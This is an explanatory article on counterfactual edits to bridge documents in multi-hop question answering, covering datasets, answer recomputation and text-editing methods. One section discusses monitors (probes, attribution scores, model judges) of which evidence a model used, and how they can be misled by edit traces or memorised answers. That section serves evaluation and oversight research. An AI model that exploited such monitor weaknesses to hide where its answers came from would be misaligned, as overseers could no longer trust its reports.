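# Counterfactual edits to bridge evidence in multi-hop retrieval questions

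## Multi-hop questions and what an edit to a bridge document should change

Counterfactual edits to bridge evidence test whether a question-answering system uses the documents supplied to it. The tester changes one intermediate fact in one document, works out what the answer should now be, and then checks whether the system's answer changes to match.

These systems usually combine a retriever, which searches a collection for texts relevant to the question, with a reader, a language model that produces an answer from them. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) describe this arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, as grounding a model's output in external sources so that it does not rely solely on knowledge stored in its weights during training. Researchers call knowledge in the supplied text contextual and knowledge in the weights parametric. A reader has both, and its answer alone does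 not show which one it used.

Some questions need more than one document. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. To answer, one must find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, and the question never mentions him. Each step is a hop, which researchers write as a triple of subject, relation and object. The two hops here are (Radiohead, singer, Thom Yorke) and (Thom Yorke, date of birth, the answer). Yorke is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, and only this shared name links them into a chain. The triple that identifies Yorke is the bridge fact, and the document containing it is the bridge document. Documents that contain any fact in the chain are supporting documents. The rest are distractors, which dataset builders add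 to make the right facts harder to find.

Researchers who make such edits usually start from one of three datasets. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them joined by a hyperlink, and collected about 113,000 questions. In the standard setting, each question comes with two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates, using Wikipedia text and the Wikidata knowledge base, and listed the triples behind every answer. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs and the intermediate answers. An editor has to know which name in which paragraph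 is the bridge, and the intermediate answers identify it. HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences but does not list the intermediate answers.

### One question, three edits

We use an invented example throughout. The question is "In which country was the author of *The Salt Road* born?" The context contains three short documents, and the table shows their content before and after each of three edits.

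| Version | Document A | Document B | Document C | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Mara Lind | Mara Lind was born in Norway | Tomas Reyes was born in Peru | Norway |
| Redirecting edit | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Tomas Reyes | unchanged | unchanged | Peru |
| Consistent renaming | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Karin Voss | Karin Voss was born in Norway | unchanged | Norway |
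| Chain-breaking edit | unchanged | Karin Voss was born in Norway | unchanged | none |

Document A is the bridge document and Lind is the bridge entity. In the original, A and B support the answer and C is a distractor. The redirecting edit changes one name in A, so C now supplies the last hop and B becomes the distractor. The sentences about Norway and Peru stay the same. If a system's answer then changes from Norway to Peru, the edit to A must have caused the change.

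The tester fixes the expected answer, Peru, before running any model. In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the same logic to facts stored inside a model. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to who is married to the Prime Minister must change as well. They were testing methods for updating a model's own knowledge, whereas a bridge edit changes only the text the model is given.

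Consistent renaming requires a name that appears nowhere else in the context. If the editor had written Reyes into both A and B, the documents would list two countries of birth for him. The answer also stays the same only if the later facts do not change. Yun and colleagues replace every object in the chain, including the final answer, with a fictional one, so their rewritten documents still link together but support a new answer.

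After the chain-breaking edit, the text still mentions Norway but links it to Karin Voss, who has no connection with the novel. The documents no longer contain enough information to answer the question, so a good system should decline to answer from them.

A system that answers Norway to all four versions is right on the original and after the renaming, and wrong only after the redirecting and chain-breaking edits.

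### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

A system that answers Norway on the unedited documents may never have used document A. It may, for example, have answered from memory. Mara Lind is invented, so no model can have her birthplace in its weights, but a model may have memorized the answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia. Yun and colleagues report a language model that, with no documents at all, correctly named Mike Medavoy as founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. Researchers call this closed-book answering, and larger models do it more. In *Hi-Q* (2026), a study of how to split questions for retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer exactly on 13.1% of MuSiQue questions without documents, and GPT-5 did so on 25.0%. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions for the search, it also frequently filled in bridge entities that the retriever had never returned.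 This is arguably the bigger problem for a test of bridge evidence, because a model can go through both hops and still take the first from memory. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 presumably recall more.

The other possibility is a shortcut through a single document. If the context held only A and B, Norway would be the only country in it, and a model could pick it out from the words "in which country" alone. In a real case from Yun and colleagues, a model was asked which county the racing driver Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It correctly answered Hancock County from a paragraph about the city of Greenfield, but returned "unanswerable" when asked where Dismore was born.

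Such shortcuts are common in the older datasets. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each HotpotQA paragraph separately, so it could not combine two of them. It scored 67 F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100), close to the best multi-hop models of the time. They then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required several hops. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the distractors were weak, and in most of these only one paragraph contained the right type of entity. A further 26 had redundant wording that a reader could ignore. People who did not see the bridge paragraph scored 82 F1, nearly as high as the 87 F1 of those who saw every paragraph.

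Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to close this gap. To illustrate their argument, suppose a model gets each hop right independently with probability *p*. It completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p^k*, which for *p* = 0.9 is 0.81 at two hops and about 0.66 at four. The probability *r* of answering the last hop without the earlier ones does not shrink as the chain grows, so with *r* = 0.7 the shortcut is more likely to succeed than the full chain at four hops. The MuSiQue filter therefore rejects pairs of questions where a trained model can answer the second with the bridge name masked out. A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Although the models are old, the scores mainly reflect the datasets, because a shortcut that a weak model can exploit is also available to a strong one.

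A question's wording doesn't reliably show whether answering it takes more than one document. *Dr. Free* (2026), a method for training search agents, scores a generated question by how much more likely the target answer is with the full chain of documents than with the best shortcut context, such as a single passage or no documents. This comparison can show that reading the whole chain helps answer the question. To find out whether a given model did so on a given run, the tester has to change the evidence.

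### Why the new answer should be a predicted one

Answers can change for trivial reasons. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions a reader model had answered correctly, replaced the answer in the passage, and counted how often the model then gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. In one condition the substitute was another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter. The reader, a T5 model, still gave an answer scored as neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time. Part of that comes from strict scoring, since 40% of a sample of 40 such answers were traceable to the original answer. The rest is instability, which a test would wrongly count as success if it accepted any change in the answer.

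If a system answers Chile after the redirecting edit, its answer has changed, but there is no sign that it followed A to C, which would have led to Peru. The flip-to-target rate counts only changes to the expected answer, as a share of the cases the system answered correctly before the edit. This rate can still mislead when the context contains few possible answers. The Salt Road documents mention only two countries, so a system that dropped Norway for any reason would probably answer Peru. A serious test needs several people with different birthplaces, so that a system is unlikely to give the expected answer by accident.

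A hit can also come from simple string matching. A program that found the author's name in A, searched for the same string elsewhere and copied the nearest country would also return Peru. In *ChainCheck*, which also uses edited bridges, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) claim only that systems are sensitive to whether the bridge names match, not that they reason over meaning.

### Deleting, adding and editing the answer itself

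Deleting document A is the simplest way to break the chain. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use the term disconnected reasoning for when a system handles each supporting fact in isolation. They explain that removing one fact does not change how such a system treats the others, so its answer stays the same, whereas a system that connects the facts should behave differently. An unchanged answer after deletion therefore suggests that the system is not connecting the facts, but it does not show whether the answer came from memory or from a single-document shortcut. A changed answer is harder to interpret because there is no new correct answer to compare it with.

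Deletion also makes the context shorter and less relevant to the question. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to tell intact MuSiQue contexts from damaged ones using only surface features, such as length and word overlap. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation) was 0.922 when they removed one hop and 0.959 when they removed all the support, but only 0.568 when they swapped the bridge name in the later document. A system can therefore react to a deletion without following any chain.

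Adding a distractor doesn't change the correct answer, so the test is whether the system keeps giving it. Min and colleagues chose distractors likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its score fell from 67 to 47. After retraining on similar distractors, the model scored 60, though it still had no way to combine paragraphs. A system that passes this test may therefore only be using a better shortcut.

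Editing the final answer does yield a predicted new one. Longpre and colleagues changed a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, then checked which country the reader model named. This is a good test of whether a model follows the text over its memory. The equivalent edit in the Salt Road case is to make B give Lind's birthplace as Kenya, but a system that read only B would also answer Kenya, so the edit doesn't test the role of A.

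### Monitors and the need for known cases

A monitor is a separate check on what evidence a model used, or on whether the evidence was enough. It may be a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input), an attribution score (an estimate of how much each document contributed to the answer), or a judge (a second language model that assesses the question and the documents).

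Checking the monitor is the hard part because nobody can look up where an answer came from. Suppose the model answers Norway and an attribution score puts most of its weight on A and B. The score would look right even if the model had recalled Norway from memory, because A and B are the supporting documents.

Edits can establish both whether the documents suffice to answer the question and whether a particular model depended on A. The first follows from the edit alone. After the chain-breaking edit, the documents do not suffice, whatever any model answers. Han and colleagues get their labels this way, from an original context, one with the bridge renamed throughout, and one with it renamed only in the later document. The tester can learn the second only by running the model on both versions. If the versions differ only in the name in A and the answer reliably changes from Norway to Peru,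 the answer depended on A, and a monitor that gives A no weight is wrong.

Research on monitoring models' written reasoning uses a similar design. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) supplies a cue to the answer in some runs and omits it in others. It scores the monitor by how often the monitor attributes a correct answer to the cue when the cue was present, adjusting for answers that would have been correct without it.

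Any edit may leave an edit trace, a sign that the text was altered, such as an implausible name. Consistent renaming helps check whether a monitor is responding to these traces. A monitor that flags the chain-breaking version of the Salt Road documents seems to have detected the missing link, but if it also flags the renamed version, where the chain is intact, it is probably responding to the edit.

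## Computing the new answer after a bridge fact changes

Each hop after the first starts its lookup from the previous hop's result, so the tester finds the expected answer by redoing the lookups after the edit. Zhong and colleagues write a question with *n* hops as a chain of triples, *(s_1, r_1, o_1)* to *(s_n, r_n, o_n)*. Each object is the next triple's subject, so *o_i = s_(i+1)*. The question names *s_1*, and the answer is *o_n*.

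Let *f_i(x)* stand for the object that the documents give for subject *x* and relation *r_i*. In the Salt Road question, *r_2* is country of birth, and *f_2*(Mara Lind) is Norway. Suppose an editor replaces *o_k*, the object of hop *k*, with another entity *o′*. The hops before *k* stay as they were, hop *k* now yields *o′*, and the remaining lookups start from there:

expected answer = *f_n(… f_(k+2)(f_(k+1)(o′)) …)*

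If the edit is at the last hop, no lookups remain, so the expected answer is *o′*. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) describes how replacing one fact may change every later fact in the chain, including the final answer.

The lookups use the documents, not real-world facts. If a document gives Peru's capital as Cusco, the expected answer is Cusco, and a system that answers Lima has probably used its memory.

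A third hop makes the cascade easier to see. The question becomes "What is the capital of the country where the author of *The Salt Road* was born?" The context keeps documents A, B and C and adds three that name capitals: Oslo for Norway (D), Lima for Peru (E) and Nairobi for Kenya (F).

| Edit | Author | Country of birth | Capital (expected answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mara Lind | Norway | Oslo |
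| Hop 1: A names Tomas Reyes as the author | **Tomas Reyes** | **Peru** | **Lima** |
| Hop 2: B gives Lind's country of birth as Kenya | Mara Lind | **Kenya** | **Nairobi** |
| Hop 3: D gives Norway's capital as Bergen | Mara Lind | Norway | **Bergen** |

Bold marks the labels that change. The editor writes only one of them in each edited row, and the rest come from the documents. The edits to A and B are redirecting edits. The edit to D changes the final answer directly, so it doesn't test whether a system used A or B.

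The intermediate labels are worth storing because they help explain wrong answers. After the edit to A, a system that answers Peru seems to have followed the new author but stopped one hop short, while one that answers Oslo has followed the old chain.

### Branching questions

Some questions branch instead of forming a single chain. Trivedi and colleagues treat a question as a directed acyclic graph, a set of sub-questions connected by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one sub-question to another means the second needs the first one's answer. The questions in MuSiQue have six shapes. Three are chains, and in the other three, as *ConRAG* (2026) explains, some sub-question depends on two others that are independent of each other.

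One question with two branches asks when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. The first branch gives McDonald's and the second gives England. The last sub-question combines these results into when the first McDonald's opened in England, and the answer is 1974. If an editor changes the evidence to place Horndean in France, the tester looks up when the first McDonald's opened in France and keeps the result of the McDonaldization branch.

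For any graph, the tester marks every sub-question that depends on the edited one, directly or through others. The tester then recomputes the marked sub-questions, each after any marked ones it depends on. Unmarked sub-questions keep their old answers.

Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated a procedure of this kind. Their method splits a question into numbered steps in which later steps refer to earlier ones by number, then runs the steps in order and fills each result into the steps that need it. Crowd workers judged 85% to 90% of the generated examples valid, depending on the dataset. The method changed only the questions, but the same evaluator would work on an edited document. A reading model answers the steps that require text, so an early error can affect every step after it. A tester who has the facts stored as triples can avoid these reading errors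 by looking the facts up.

To handle branching, Yun and colleagues replace a hop's subject with an earlier hop's new object wherever that subject was the earlier hop's original object. The new objects are all fictional, so the researchers have nothing to look up.

### Comparison questions

About half of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA compare two things. In one example from Ho and colleagues, the question is which movie has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*. A system has to find each film's director and that director's date of birth, then compare the dates. The cascade gives the new date after an edit, but the answer changes only if the order of the two dates changes.

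Say Lind was born in 1950 and the author of a second invented novel, *The Glass Orchard*, was born in 1960. The question is which novel's author was born first, and the answer is *The Salt Road*. If the edit to A replaces Lind with Reyes, who was born in 1955, the answer is still *The Salt Road*, even though the author and the date changed. If Reyes was born in 1970, the answer becomes *The Glass Orchard*. If Reyes was born in 1960, the two authors tie and the question has no answer. In general, if the original values are *x < y* and the edit turns *x* into *x′*, the answer flips only when *x′ > y*.

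In yes-or-no comparison questions, a yes is easier to flip than a no. For example, Ho and colleagues also ask whether the directors of two films come from the same country. If the original answer is yes, changing one director's country to any other makes it no, but if the original answer is no, it becomes yes only when the new country matches the other director's.

Swapping the two values being compared guarantees that their order reverses. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, used this method to build edits for comparative, superlative and sorting questions. One of their questions asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. Giving each team the other's total reverses the answer, and the numbers stay plausible because both come from the original facts. They dropped cases in which the swapped facts would contradict each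 other. Superlatives are harder to flip by editing a single value, because a new largest city must be larger than every other city in the comparison.

Two-way comparisons are also weak tests because a system that guesses at random between the two answers after the edit will be right half the time.

### When the cascade gives the wrong label

**The old and new entities can lead to the same answer.** If Reyes had also been born in Norway, the answer would still be Oslo after the edit to A, so it wouldn't show whether a system had followed the edit or ignored it. Once the old and new chains reach the same entity, they end at the same answer because the remaining lookups are identical. For example, a MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died has a chain from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Changing Belfast to Glasgow replaces Northern Ireland with Scotland,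 but the currency is still the pound.

Changing a bridge fact most often leaves the answer the same when the relation has few possible values. There are at most seven continents, so two entities drawn independently from the same pool will share a continent at least a seventh of the time, and usually much more often. The remedy is to compute the new answer first and choose a different replacement if the answer hasn't changed.

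**A relation can have several objects.** The formula assumes that each lookup returns only one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, note that when a relation allows many objects, adding one leaves the others true. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister. If document A added Reyes as a co-author instead of replacing Lind, the documents would support both Oslo and Lima. The editor therefore has to replace the old object completely.

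The later relations need checking too, because a relation that has one value for the old entity may have several for the new one. Another MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in the colonial holding on Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country. Prazeres is in Portugal, Aruba's continent is given as South America, and the holding is Brazil. If an edit moves Prazeres to Spain, the next lookup has no single result, because Spain governed much of South America. Ho and colleagues discarded questions with more than one true answer when they built their dataset, but edited questions need the same check because an edit can introduce new answers.

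**The new entity may lack the next fact.** If no document gives a country of birth for Reyes, the edit to A breaks the chain instead of redirecting it. Choosing a replacement of the same type doesn't guarantee that the fact exists. For example, a living author can replace a dead one in document A, but then a question about where the author died has no answer. If the new name is real, a model may also fill the gap from memory with an answer that is true but that the documents don't support.

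**Other evidence in the context may still support the old answer.** Suppose the context also includes a festival program that lists Mara Lind as the author of *The Salt Road*. After the edit to A, the documents name two different authors and support two different capitals. A sentence that mentions "the Norwegian-born author of *The Salt Road*" causes the same problem, because it links the book to Norway without naming the bridge entity.

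Family relations produce less obvious bypasses. Ho and colleagues used 28 logical rules to write questions in which one relation stands for two hops, such as one asking for a paternal grandfather when the documents give only each man's father. In their example, the father of the 7th Earl of Exeter is the 6th Earl, whose father is the 5th. If an editor gives the 7th Earl a new father but leaves in a sentence that names his paternal grandfather, that sentence still supports the old answer. Cohen and colleagues listed such dependencies by hand for each relation they used. Changing a person's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The cascade misses these side effects because it follows only the relations in the question.

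### Why both continuations should stay in the context

The Salt Road context deliberately includes Reyes's country of birth in the original version, where the answer doesn't depend on it, and keeps Lind's country of birth in the edited version, where her name no longer appears in A.

If document C appeared only in the edited version, that version would have both a new name in A and an extra document. A system might then answer Lima because it favored the new document, without reading A. Leaving C out of the original would also bring back the single-document shortcut, since Norway would be the only country of birth in the context.

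Removing document B after the edit creates the opposite problem. The text would no longer give Norway as a country of birth, so even a system that ignored A would be pushed toward Peru. For the test to be fair, the old answer must stay in the text as a tempting mistake. If both versions include both continuations, they differ only in the name in A.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built this requirement into a synthetic dataset. Each of the 250 items has a list of simple facts about entities with made-up names and a question that takes two to six hops to answer. For every hop, they prepared a version of the item with one altered fact. The original list already contains the facts needed to continue from the alternative entity.

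The number of extra facts needed to compute the new answer grows with the length of the chain. In an *n*-hop chain, an edit at hop *k* requires *n − k* further facts about the new entity and those that follow it. To allow one redirecting edit at each bridge, the context needs up to *n(n − 1)/2* extra facts. The Salt Road question needs three (Reyes's country of birth and the capitals of Peru and Kenya), and a six-hop chain needs up to fifteen. Fewer are enough if some of the alternative chains share facts, though these chains must not rejoin the original.

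Ordinary distractors do not necessarily supply the facts needed to compute the new answer. To make the context confusing, Yun and colleagues add false chains to each question, one diverging at each hop, and give the false hops different relations from the true ones. An editor who needs another author's country of birth cannot use a false chain that gives the city where that author studied.

### MQuAKE: new answers from a knowledge graph

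For MQuAKE (2023), Zhong and colleagues computed new answers using facts from Wikidata. They took 37 common relations and the most heavily linked fifth of entities, then sampled chains of two to four facts with no loops or repeated relations. In each chain they edited one or more facts, replacing the object with one that the same relation has elsewhere in Wikidata, so a creator was replaced by another creator and a city by another city. They then followed the remaining relations from the new object and kept the edit only if Wikidata had the facts needed to reach an answer and that answer differed from the old one.

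One example question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. One edit changes the creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow. Another edit moves the university's headquarters from Glasgow to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing.

A single edit is easier to interpret than two together. Changing only the creator would make the answer Glasgow. Moving only the University of Glasgow to Beijing would leave the answer as Emeryville, because the original chain never passes through the university. An answer of Beijing should therefore mean that the system used both edits, but the system could also be repeating the word from the edit. Of the 9,218 counterfactual cases in the full dataset, 5,463 involve two or more edits.

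MQuAKE edits a model's knowledge rather than its documents, so the questions come without supporting text and the model has to recall the continuations from its weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J, an open model from 2021, could recall. This filter serves the same purpose as keeping both continuations in the context. Some of the dataset's labels were also wrong because edits in different cases conflicted, so *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses a version cut to 2,002 cases.

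GPT-J answered 40.5% of the MQuAKE questions before editing and at most 8.0% afterward when it had to answer directly, even though the best editing methods had successfully inserted the individual facts. Later work still finds this problem. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking which country the world's tallest building is in. Editing the first hop so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower should change the answer to France, while editing the second hop so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain should change it to Spain. When they changed a single layer of GPT-J, the model answered at best 28.3% of the questions with an edited first hop and 10.0% of those with an edited second hop. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests cases where the edited fact's new object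 is only a bridge and the answer is something the model had already learned about that object. Ordinary fine-tuning and CaKE, a specialized editing method, each got about 30% of these right on all three models tested.

Low scores of this kind don't show that models ignore edited documents. A fact edited into a model's weights may not be stored in a form the model can use for the next hop, whereas the model can read a fact in the prompt. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on questions that combined a recently added fact with another fact about its object. The model scored 74.8% with the new fact in the prompt and 47.8% when an editing method had written it into the weights.

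### ProsQA: flipping an answer by changing one sentence

Bypasses are hard to rule out in ordinary prose, but a program can check every path in a small artificial world. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, did this with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles made of sentences like "Every wug is a blicket." A typical question is whether Max is a blicket or a dax. Each sentence is an arrow from one category to another in a graph, and the correct answer is the category that can be reached from Max.

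Their algorithm looks for one arrow that it can redirect so that the answer flips:

1. It takes the last arrow on the original path, say from wug to blicket, and points it at the other candidate, so that the sentence becomes "Every wug is a dax."
2. It searches the whole graph again from Max. If dax is now reachable and blicket is not, it accepts the edit.
3. If blicket is still reachable by another route, it lists the arrows that every route from Max to blicket must use. It tries redirecting each of these to dax, with the same check.
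4. If none of them works, it rejects the puzzle.

The algorithm accepted 405 of 500 test puzzles. Redirecting the last arrow was enough in 335 of them, and the search for an arrow without a bypass succeeded in the other 70. In the remaining 95, every arrow had a bypass, so no single edit could change the answer. The simple cascade would have mislabeled all 95, because it would have followed the redirected arrow to dax and missed the surviving route to blicket.

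The filter also shifts the mix of puzzles toward longer reasoning chains. It accepted 66.8% of puzzles with three reasoning steps and all 12 with six.

The changed fact always leads directly to the new answer, so *o′* in the formula is the answer and no lookups remain. This makes the change closer to an edit at the last hop than to the Salt Road edit, which swaps one author for another. A model still has to work out that Max is a wug before it can use the changed sentence. But the test doesn't show whether the model can continue from a new intermediate entity, and Jin and colleagues caution that a model could also pass it through a shortcut.

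They used the pairs to study latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps internally instead of writing them out. The training method COCONUT gradually replaces written steps with internal ones. Over ten epochs of COCONUT training, GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its flip-to-target rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, so both of these small models became more accurate while relying less on the facts that determined the answer.

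## Writing the edited documents

An editor can change the triple (*The Salt Road*, author, Mara Lind) by replacing one name, but a real document may also refer to Lind by her surname, by pronouns and by details that fit only her. The edited text must state the new triple, no longer state the old one and otherwise stay the same, and these aims often conflict.

Editors mostly use exact string replacement, rewriting by a language model, or a small artificial knowledge base that replaces natural text. The table shows each method applied to a slightly longer version of document A.

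| Version | Text of document A |
|---|---|
| Original | *The Salt Road* is a 1987 novel by Mara Lind. Lind began it in Oslo, where she worked as a nurse. |
| Exact replacement of the full name | *The Salt Road* is a 1987 novel by Tomas Reyes. Lind began it in Oslo, where she worked as a nurse. |
| Rewriting by a language model | *The Salt Road* is a 1987 novel by Tomas Reyes. Reyes began it in Lima, where he worked as a nurse. |
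| Artificial fact | The author of Morvane is Teslip. |

Exact replacement leaves Lind in the second sentence as the person who began the book. The rewritten version reads well, but the model also changed Oslo to Lima. Document A now contains a clue to Peru, so a system could guess the new answer without document C. The artificial fact avoids both problems because it contains only the triple.

### Exact string replacement

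A program replaces every occurrence of one string with another. The rest of the text stays identical, so the editor knows exactly how the versions differ. Han and colleagues make their edits this way and use a second program to confirm that nothing else changed.

The drawback is that the program doesn't account for meaning. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used replacement to build 99,094 single-passage questions with changed answers. Its program labels each name by type, draws a substitute of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names, and tries again if the lengths are too different. When it replaced Chicago with Amritsar, David Soul's birthplace became "Amritsar, Illinois", and a baseball team in the passage became the Amritsar White Sox. The substitution passed the type check because both names are cities. The program also doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations.

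Sometimes the old name is part of a string that should not change. Han and colleagues' construction checks found that the bridge name was part of the answer in 487 of 6,944 MuSiQue training candidates, so replacing the name would also have changed the answer.

Even after every occurrence of an answer is replaced, the remaining text can still imply it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes replacing every occurrence of the answer in the supporting paragraphs of HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. A pair of original and edited versions passed only if a second model gave the matching answer to each, and 683 HotpotQA pairs and 417 MuSiQue pairs did. The paper acknowledges that some edited paragraphs may still imply the old answer, as Oslo does in the Salt Road passage.

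### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can replace a name and update the words that depend on it. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) give GPT-4o-mini the question, the passage, the old answer and a new answer of the same type. They prompt it to replace the old answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, and to leave everything else alone. With those instructions, a model should change "Lind" to "Reyes" and "she" to "he".

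A language model can also treat several words as one claim. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* in which a writer's birthplace changes from "Paris, France" to "Berlin, Germany". Replacing only "Paris" would have produced "Berlin, France". They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, change one claim in one passage, update any repetitions of it, and keep the title and unrelated text. This produced an edit that passed their checks for 71.0% of 7,276 questions. The share was 88% for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 60% for MuSiQue, perhaps because 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are built from templates and have simpler evidence.

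In exchange, the editor gives up some control. A program can confirm that the other passages are untouched, but checking that the model changed only one claim within a passage takes judgment. Generated text may also carry stylistic traces, and Yun and colleagues warn that readers might exploit these instead of reasoning from the text. An editor can reduce this risk by having the same model rewrite the original passage too, keeping Lind's name, so that both versions share its style.

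### Artificial facts and inserted sentences

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replace natural text with facts that all follow the pattern "The r of X is Y", where the entities are pseudo-words of at most three tokens (the word pieces a model reads). These sentences have no pronouns or page titles to repair, and a program can work out the answers from the finished prompt. The program passed all 1,000 of their checks. However, the text doesn't resemble real documents. A model that handles these lists may still fail to connect two encyclopedia pages, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane caution that more natural reasoning may differ.

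*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves real passages in place as background and inserts new sentences about invented people and things, such as "Evan Hale's son, Liam Hale, wrote Winter Letters." It also inserts a competing path in which Evan's nephew wrote a different manuscript, now in a different museum, so a reader has to notice which relative the question asks about. The question uses the invented names.

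Tao and colleagues record where each fact appears, so they can delete it precisely. A tester could also redirect the chain by changing one inserted sentence, with no old aliases to find. However, a sentence about Evan Hale may look out of place in an article about someone else.

### Repairing the Salt Road passages

**Aliases and pronouns.** The editor needs a list of every form of the old name, including surnames, initials and pen names. The new name shouldn't share any of them. If Mara Lind became Karin Lind, a later mention of "Lind" could refer to either woman. Han and colleagues therefore require that the old and new entities share no aliases. Choosing a substitute of the same gender is easier than rewriting the pronouns. If document C described a woman, "she" could stay in document A.

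**Dates.** If document C gave Reyes's year of birth as 1979, he would have been eight when he published *The Salt Road* in 1987. Ju and colleagues have a similar case, in which the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori, presumably the twelfth-century Japanese military leader. The editor could choose an older author or remove 1987 from the text. If the editor removes the date, it should be removed from both versions, and the same applies to Oslo.

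**Page titles.** The redirecting edit leaves document B unchanged, so its title can stay "Mara Lind". If the chain-breaking edit kept that title above text about Karin Voss, the page would still link the two names. The second passage's title is the bridge entity in every 2WikiMultiHopQA example that Han and colleagues used, so they change the title as well as the text.

A bridge fact can also appear on the bridge entity's own page. If only Lind's biography mentioned *The Salt Road*, replacing her name with Reyes's would create a second biography of Reyes with a different country of birth. The editor would have to move the sentence about the novel to Reyes's page, which changes two documents instead of one.

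The festival program that still lists Lind as the author needs the same edit as document A. Han and colleagues checked their chain-breaking edits for a related problem, in which another passage mentions the bridge and rebuilds the chain. They found it in 172 of the 6,944 training candidates and 30 of the 504 validation candidates, all of which would have had the wrong label.

### Real substitutes or invented names

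Using a real person as the substitute can conflict with what a model learned in training. If a document names James Watt as the creator of *WALL-E*, the model may disregard it and answer using what it learned about Andrew Stanton. It may also use Watt's name from the document but rely on training for where he worked, and so give the expected answer without the document that states it.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) suggests how much a model's memory of real facts can help. It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts given in the prompt, with reasoning switched off. On six-hop questions with invented names, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two scored at chance. With real names, the three models scored between 36% and 71%. The real facts were unedited, so the models' memory matched the prompt at every hop. After a redirecting edit, memory would conflict with the text at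 the changed hop but could still help with the later ones.

If the new entity has an invented name, the model cannot have memorized facts about it. Han and colleagues build a second set of edits with fictional names that match a real name's capitalization and number of tokens. However, these edits rename only the bridge, so the question may still be about a real film whose director the model has memorized. Tao and colleagues also invent the entities in the question.

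Invented names also overlap less with the question's wording than real names do. Han and colleagues rejected test cases in which the swap had changed how the passage's words matched the question. They rejected 125 of 463 cases with real substitutes (27%), but only 36 of 270 with invented ones (13%).

Inventing every entity takes more writing and may make the edit more noticeable. No existing page gives an invented author's country of birth, so the editor has to write document C and include it in both versions. A made-up name may look odd among real ones, although real names can look odd too, as in "Amritsar, Illinois". Inventing every entity is still arguably the cleaner way to test dependence on a bridge, and a second set with real names can then show how much the model's memory interferes.

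### CRiT-QA: replacing the whole chain

Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA (July 2026) by keeping MuSiQue's questions and replacing the facts behind them. A language model carries out the main steps:

1. It converts MuSiQue's sub-questions and intermediate answers into triples. The supporting paragraphs stay, and MuSiQue's own distractors go.
2. It replaces every object with an invented one, but keeps the relations and any subjects that come from the question.
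3. Where a subject was the object of an earlier hop, it uses that object's replacement, so the new triples still connect.
4. It rewrites the supporting paragraphs to fit the new chain and produces the new final answer.
5. For a question with *N* hops, it creates *N* distractor chains, each leaving the correct chain at a different hop. The false objects have the same types as the correct ones, but the relations have different meanings.
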